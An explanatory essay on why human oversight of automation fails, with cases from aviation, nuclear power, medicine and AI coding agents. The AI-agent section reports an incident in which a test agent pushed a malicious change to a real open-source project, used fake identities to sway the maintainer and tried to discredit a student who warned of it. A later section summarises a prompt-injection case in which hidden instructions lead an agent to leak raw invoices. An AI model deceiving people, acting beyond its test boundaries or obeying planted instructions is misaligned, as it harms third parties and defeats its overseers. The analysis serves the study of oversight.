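Programmers who use AI agents now do a lot of this kind of checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

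According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 5% of users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows any command.

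Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each worked on a programming task in a test environment, one request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The decline was much steeper than the one Mackworth found, although his participants had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for.

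Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides whether a command may run. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and let through 116 dangerous ones. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so a system that stopped a command if auto mode blocked it or a tester refused it would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

If the testers' refusals had been independent of auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer than half that number, apparently because the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to recognise. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs for a similar reason.

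The 13.6% may not hold generally, because the testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since Claude Code is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. Its experiment measured only one side of the formula. A full comparison of auto mode with human review requires knowing how often each stopped a safe command.

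Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users were far more critical when Claude presented a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste. But users reading a plan also know what the program is for and have only one decision to make. By the sixtieth individual command, they may not know why the agent needs to run it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

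Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that an organisation with enough people to review every automated decision properly wouldn't need the machine, because those people could make the decisions themselves. This is too strong where checking is much quicker than doing the work, as it is with many plans, but it applies much better where checking is slow, as it is for curl's maintainers.

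### Michigan's benefit-fraud system

Outside the laboratory, the same system rarely runs both with and without human review, but MIDAS, used by Michigan's unemployment agency, seems to have done so. It flagged people for suspected fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these automatic findings to be wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

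The error rate with human review was less than half the rate without it, but the two rates come from different cases, and the difference looks too large for review alone to explain. Suppose 93 of 100 accusations are false. To bring the share of false findings down to 44% while keeping all seven true ones, reviewers would have to dismiss 87 or 88 of the 93. They would be catching 94% of the false accusations, about twice the rate Skitka's students managed with perfectly reliable gauges in front of them.

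The reviewed cases therefore probably differed from the others before staff saw them. For example, staff may have mainly reviewed cases in which the person had answered the questionnaire, which would have given them evidence that MIDAS lacked in the other cases. If so, the figures reflect the value of hearing from the accused at least as much as the value of human review. They still suggest that human review helps, because a person who reads an answer is very unlikely to do worse than a system that treats a failure to answer as guilt.

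After review, 44% of the findings were still wrong, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Reviewers who see only the cases a machine flags also can't correct the ones it misses. Clyde points out that content moderators on social networks have the same problem, since the software chooses which posts they see.

### What people add

Almost all of these experiments measure whether people notice errors that a researcher has planted and already knows how to correct. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that this view of people leaves out most of what they contribute. No designer can foresee all the conditions in which people will use a system, and Hollnagel and Dekker think systems mostly work because people keep adapting to the conditions that designers missed.

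One example comes from a hospital that had introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard display made it hard for the anaesthetists to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, the staff relabelled the channels, adjusted the sensors and set up a different screen. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. A researcher who counted errors during operations would have credited the equipment with a performance that depended on the staff.

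This kind of contribution can catch wrong requirements, which Leveson says cause the worst software problems. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can see that the estimate doesn't apply. The program meets its requirements, and a second program written from the same requirements would give the same answer.

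Plenty of programs run for years without anyone adjusting them, so Hollnagel and Dekker go too far when they say that no system could function without this human variability. Their claim is also hard to test, because adaptations are rarely recorded unless they fail and lead to accident reports. But the claim is a good reason to treat the catch rates from experiments as a measure of one task, checking a stream of mostly correct results, which people are especially bad at.

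People did much better at a different task during an incident in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing AI agents' hacking abilities with the developers' safety filters switched off. On 28 July, according to AISI, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they stopped all related tests.

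The project's maintainer had to approve the change. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the agent used fake identities to try to win the maintainer over, and that the maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Its wider review of 122 test runs found 19 actions involving real people or organisations, across ten runs. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

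SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had read the proposed change and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit the student. Nobody had appointed the student as an overseer, and the project could not have counted on a stranger to step in.

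We can't tell from one success how often maintainers catch such changes, and the attempts people stop are easier to count than the ones they miss. But a second person seems to have helped here, while adding one made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Skitka's pairs sat together watching the same screen, and the same aid directed both people's attention. The student looked at the code separately, without a machine's recommendation that it was safe. The maintainer had a single proposed change to decide on and could refuse it without stopping anything already running.

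## Why does training leave overseers unprepared?

Overseers can be unprepared for three reasons. Nobody may have told them how the machine works. They may know how it works but have never practised handling the rare emergency in which it fails. Or they may have lost the ability to do the job themselves by leaving it to the machine, which researchers call skill fade. A clearer manual helps with missing information but does little for someone whose skill has faded, so it matters which of these problems contributed to a given accident.

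### The Boeing 737 MAX

Missing information was a major cause of the two 737 MAX crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed too steep an angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

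The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. On the aircraft's next flight, to Jakarta, false readings from the sensor set off MCAS. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

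On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

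The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the request.

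Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The FAA instead approved a computer-based course that it expected to take about two hours.

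Boeing still relied on these pilots to deal with any malfunction of MCAS. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the test result, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

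### What could better training have changed?

Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The flight to Jakarta the day before the crash suggests that information alone might have saved the Lion Air crew. The third pilot on that flight could not have read about MCAS in the manual, but was not flying the plane and so had time to think. The crew who died the next day had no explanation of MCAS, and the log did not mention the switches.

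Boeing had sent airlines a description of MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, and Ethiopian investigators reported in 2019 that the crew cut the power to the stabiliser. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They seem to have switched the power on again, and the software then pushed the nose down again. They needed to act sooner and control their speed while several alarms were sounding. A simulator session could have let them practise this, so the lack of practice may have mattered more here than the lack of information.

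There is little sign that skill fade caused either crash. Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand. The captains would have spent much of that time on autopilot, so they may have lost some skill, but both crashes can be explained without it.

Training could only have improved the odds. Even if it had enabled 95 crews out of 100 to recover, one bad sensor would still have destroyed an aircraft in five of every 100 such malfunctions. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the House committee that manufacturers should design aircraft without "inadvertent traps" before asking pilots to cope with emergencies.

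In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. In January 2020 it recommended simulator sessions, which it had worked hard to avoid.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The 737 MAX pilots lacked information that Boeing could have given them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a problem that remains even when the manufacturer hides nothing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

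Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators the remaining cases, which tend to include the hardest ones. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year, shared equally among five operators. Without automation, each operator handles 40 a year. If automation handles 99% of the disturbances, only two a year are left, and each operator handles one about every two and a half years.

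Bainbridge argues that taking over from automation requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new operating level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overcorrect like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's corrections.

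Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also find it easier to recall what they use often. In 1983 many supervisors had once run their plants by hand, so Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

Finally, operators usually have to step in because something is wrong. This takes more skill than usual, but lack of practice has made them less skilled. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

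The logic is convincing, but the evidence in 1983 was thin in places. Bainbridge cited comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators to show what manual skill looks like. These comparisons show that experience matters, but not how quickly an expert loses skill. Measuring that loss requires testing the same people before and after they start relying on a machine.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

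A Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, comes close to such a test. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations at four centres in the three months before they introduced such a system, in late 2021, with unaided examinations in the three months after. The comparison was possible because the system was on for some days and off for others.

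The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Skill fade is only one possible explanation, because the centres' work changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

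The results with AI give some reason to think that a difference in the patients explains the drop in unaided detection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight points, so the rate with AI should have been around 30% if the doctors' unaided rate was really 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

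The drop was also uneven. Detection fell by 15 points among the five female doctors, but by only 3 among the 14 men, which could be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Budzyń and colleagues also note that detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would happen if those centres had just had an unusually good few months.

Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues, discussing whether the passage of time could have affected the results, say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is a good reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas. They more plausibly got used to having the machine search for adenomas and looked less carefully when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders,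 also suspected overreliance. Careless looking is still dangerous, but doctors could probably correct it faster than a real loss of skill.

Okumura and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern with the same kind of AI assistance. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls their work "a reassuring signal".

### Programmers who learn with AI

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had learned their job long before they used AI, programmers who start with an AI assistant may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used an unfamiliar code library, a set of ready-made functions for handling several jobs at once. PPC Land reports that the sample was 52 software engineers.

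All of them then took a quiz on the library. According to Anthropic, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which someone supervising an AI programmer has to do.

The group without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that this seems to have helped them learn. An assistant that prevents errors also removes some chances to learn, which fits Bainbridge's point that people learn how a system behaves by trying things and seeing the results.

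The experiment was small and covered one library in one short session. The AI group might have caught up with more practice. But the experiment assigned participants randomly, so it gives much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study does that AI help caused the difference, at least for people learning something new.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers gave people logic puzzles without help, then with optional AI help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round. People chose whether to ask, so some who did may already have been struggling. The easier the researchers made it to get help, the more people used it.

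AI does not seem to affect all learners the same way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice associated with AI correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more while others use it to avoid practice, though the two groups probably differ in more than talent.

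### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. A good overseer has to look for evidence, consider alternatives and know the subject well. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, but agents take over most of it.

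They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that sound confident, and their plans will be even harder to question.

The evidence supports parts of this argument better than the whole. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that people learn less when AI does the work. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that people become less careful during a long session of approvals. Neither result shows that people lose skills they already have, because beginners can't lose a skill they never learned and tiredness usually passes after a break. To show that supervising agents wears down existing skills, researchers would need to test experienced overseers, have them supervise agents for several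 months, and test them again. None of the studies above did this. The colonoscopy study comes closest, but its doctors did the examinations themselves with an aid, and the cause of their decline is uncertain. The feedback loop is also still a hypothesis.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives one reason why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. The records that AI companies collect cover huge numbers of users but do not show what those users can do unaided. The paper concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

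Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills in the process. These are their own impressions, and a person can complete unfamiliar work with AI without being able to judge it. Still, supervisors who carefully read an agent's code every day get practice in reading code, though not in writing it.

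Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to follow as they happen. Their reply seems right about how difficult it is to oversee an agent, but it doesn't show that overseers' skills decline.

### Can drills and manual practice close the gap?

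Overseers who lack practice could get more by regularly doing the underlying task without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Bainbridge had suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical.

Aviation has used both methods for decades, and its experience suggests that some skills need more practice than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This weakens Bainbridge's premise about manual skill, at least for pilots,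 but supports her premise about knowledge. A few minutes of hand-flying may therefore exercise a skill that pilots largely keep without much practice.

Drills can also be too predictable. Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that airline pilots responded promptly to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. One was a stall, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to recover from in 2009. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that varied, unpredictable training helped pilots cope with a later surprise. The study had only 20 pilots, but varying the training costs little for an airline that already owns a simulator.

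No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general problem-solving strategies, and notes the irony of training them to follow instructions and then relying on them for their intelligence. A simulator can also misrepresent a known fault. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had to correct simulator software that did not reproduce how hard it can be to move the stabiliser by hand.

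Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who supervise agents another kind of practice by planting known errors in the agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers would have more errors to find and would learn how well they are doing. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Losing that trust is a serious problem in a control room, where an operator who distrusts a working system may switch it off, but it is a smaller problem for a programmer who has started approving commands without reading them.

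Drills for supervising agents will also go out of date faster than drills for flying. A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for ten years, and an engine failure at take-off will be much the same throughout. A programmer may use several models in one year, each with its own kinds of mistakes, so practice at catching one model's errors may do little to prepare them for catching the next model's errors.

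## How do interfaces hide what the machine is doing?

Practice helps overseers only if they can tell what the machine is doing. A nurse running an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, needs to know the present rate and what the pump will do when the bag runs out. The nurse also needs some idea of how far to trust the reading and an independent way to check it, such as looking at how much fluid is left in the bag. Displays often show little beyond the machine's present state, and in two of the best-documented accidents with automated equipment, they showed even that incorrectly.

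### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam for more than two hours.

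The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room light indicating a closed valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The light was not connected to anything that measured the valve's position.

The operators also lacked an instrument that would have exposed the mistake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that nothing measured the water level around the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and assumed that the core was covered if the tank held enough water. But the stuck-open valve was at the top of this tank, so water rose in the tank while the core was losing it.

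Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators thought the system was about to overfill, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core partly melted. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency water running, it would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open. The radiation releases were small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

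The operators had other evidence of a leak, which they missed or discounted. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Several instruments went off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, built a full-size model of the control room from photographs. They found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. The operators had already made 800 changes to the labels.

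Malone and colleagues blamed the equipment, procedures and training rather than the operators. An earlier incident supports their view. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. Little harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed the valve's backup after about 20 minutes. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned other plants. Two crews drew the same wrong conclusion from the same reading, which suggests that a third would have too.

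### Therac-25, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. In electron mode, it spread an electron beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode used about 100 times as much current, because the electrons had to strike a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the X-rays' energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine used the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, trace six known overdoses from the eleven machines in use.

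On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e", and pressed return to confirm the remaining entries, which were correct. She did all this within eight seconds.

The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but a programming fault made it stop checking after the first part of that period. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, did register the correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected entry, along with the messages "verified" and "beam ready".

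When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine listed this as "dose input 2", and the manual didn't explain it. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested the dose was too low. The radiation sensors had probably been overwhelmed, and the software had no warning for that.

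The machine treated the problem as a minor pause, which the operator could clear by pressing "P". She pressed it as the patient was getting up to find help, and the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident. Within three weeks of that first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

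AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they found that it depended on how fast she typed. Hager needed practice to reproduce it at will. An experienced operator could trigger the malfunction that killed these patients by working efficiently, even if an unhurried tester had run the machine for years without seeing it.

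The same fault existed in an earlier model, the Therac-20, where it was only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, new students learning to use the machine blew fuses as often as three times a week because they edited their entries in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, separate circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off if the equipment was set up incorrectly. AECL had replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25. The company's safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no justification for the figure.

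Leveson and Turner argue that the particular coding error mattered less than a design that relied on software for safety. The Therac-20 is strong evidence for this, since it had the same error but harmed nobody. Its interlocks also exposed trouble that the screen couldn't show, because a blown fuse was a sign that didn't come from the software, although it took an inquisitive physicist to work out what it meant.

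### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode from its actual one. The Tyler operator's case was unusual because the screen was wrong, so closer attention to it would not have helped. More often the screen is correct, but the person doesn't notice the mode or doesn't realise what it implies.

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 to 900 feet a minute at their speed. The autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, almost four times as fast. The cockpit display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate, so the two were easy to confuse.

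Pilots also tend not to look at the mode display. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported tracking the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing, and they often failed to notice when it changed mode by itself. Ships have similar problems. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the steering.

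### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, because most of them have not mattered. The operator at Tyler said she had become insensitive to the machine's malfunctions. According to Leveson and Turner, a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If each had taken ten minutes to investigate, the clinic would have lost nearly seven hours of treatment on those days. Operators had also heard in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

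In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make these malfunctions stop the treatment completely, so that operators could not continue by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press it from five to three. Operators still had to decide which stops were dangerous, and they had no better way to tell.

A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Modern hospitals have even more alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues reported in 2014 that monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including about 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

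These figures measure how many alarms people face, but not how much worse they respond as a result. Anthropic's experiment comes closer to measuring that, because testers stopped far fewer of the planted dangerous commands after dozens of harmless requests.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

People who oversee AI systems often ask for more insight into the system's reasoning. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer again themselves, then found this far too slow.

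The participants then designed the interface they would have liked. They wanted scores showing how confident the AI was, highlights on the passages that had decided a mark, and a clearer idea of their own role. One said they would start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Some groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it encouraged people to go through the answers one by one. Faas and colleagues recorded what overseers wanted and what frustrated them, but did not test whether the new designs helped them catch more errors.

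Experiments suggest that an explanation helps mainly when it makes the answer easier to check. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system's help, and found that explanations made them less likely to accept its answers blindly when the maze was hard. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route, but checking a paragraph of plausible reasoning may take as long as doing the task.

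Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with AI agents that use a web browser. Most agents display a running record of their steps, and the researchers compared ways of summarising it. People caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and did best with a summary organised around what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

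The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (a Hedges' g of 0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85), so the interface did not clearly make their reviews safer. These figures are rough because only twelve people took part in each study.

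Confidence scores adjust people's trust more reliably than they improve their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that the scores helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right, but did not make the decisions people made with it more accurate. To correct the answers they have learned to doubt, people also need to know something the model doesn't.

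The scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones, and current agents' scores do this poorly. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer can check only 20. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, a reviewer who checks the 20 least confident answers will find about four errors, the same as by choosing 20 at random.

### What an approval request leaves out

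An AI agent that asks for permission usually shows the next command or its own description of what it is about to do, and either can mislead the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files contributed to 31 of 290 problem reports. It gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file.

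The agent's account can also be wrong. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, an agent ordering food recorded that it had added three items to the shopping cart. The user believed this, but the cart held only two. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the record showed what should have happened, and the user needed to look at the cart to see what had actually happened.

Even an accurate description of the next step may not be enough for a user to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the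 user has no reason to refuse.

Their remedy is a separate program that records what the agent does and tracks which files it made from which data. The approval screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoices. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user must judge whether it is one. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers, who each decided on six safe and six unsafe requests.

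| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

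Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions could be chance. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and 7 of 30 such requests got through with either version. This is disappointing because people most need help with these cases.

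With the extra context, people also refused slightly more safe requests, though this too could be chance. If the rates held in a workplace where 1% of requests were unsafe, then out of 10,000 requests, people shown the fullest version would refuse about 31 more unsafe ones and about 580 more safe ones than people shown the short description. Those extra refusals would be worthwhile if an unsafe request could leak a company's accounts, but not if it could only misname a file. However, half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

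The more certain drawback is the extra time. Someone who handles 200 requests a day would spend about 54 minutes on them with the short description and 1 hour 51 minutes with the full context. People already switch the checks off to avoid such interruptions, so longer requests are only practical if there are fewer of them. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez propose letting automated checks decide which outputs need a person in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), though they have not tested this with users. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers cared about whether an action matched what they had asked for and whether they could undo it. These concerns suggest that reading a file could go ahead without a request, while deleting one or sending it outside the company could require the full context.

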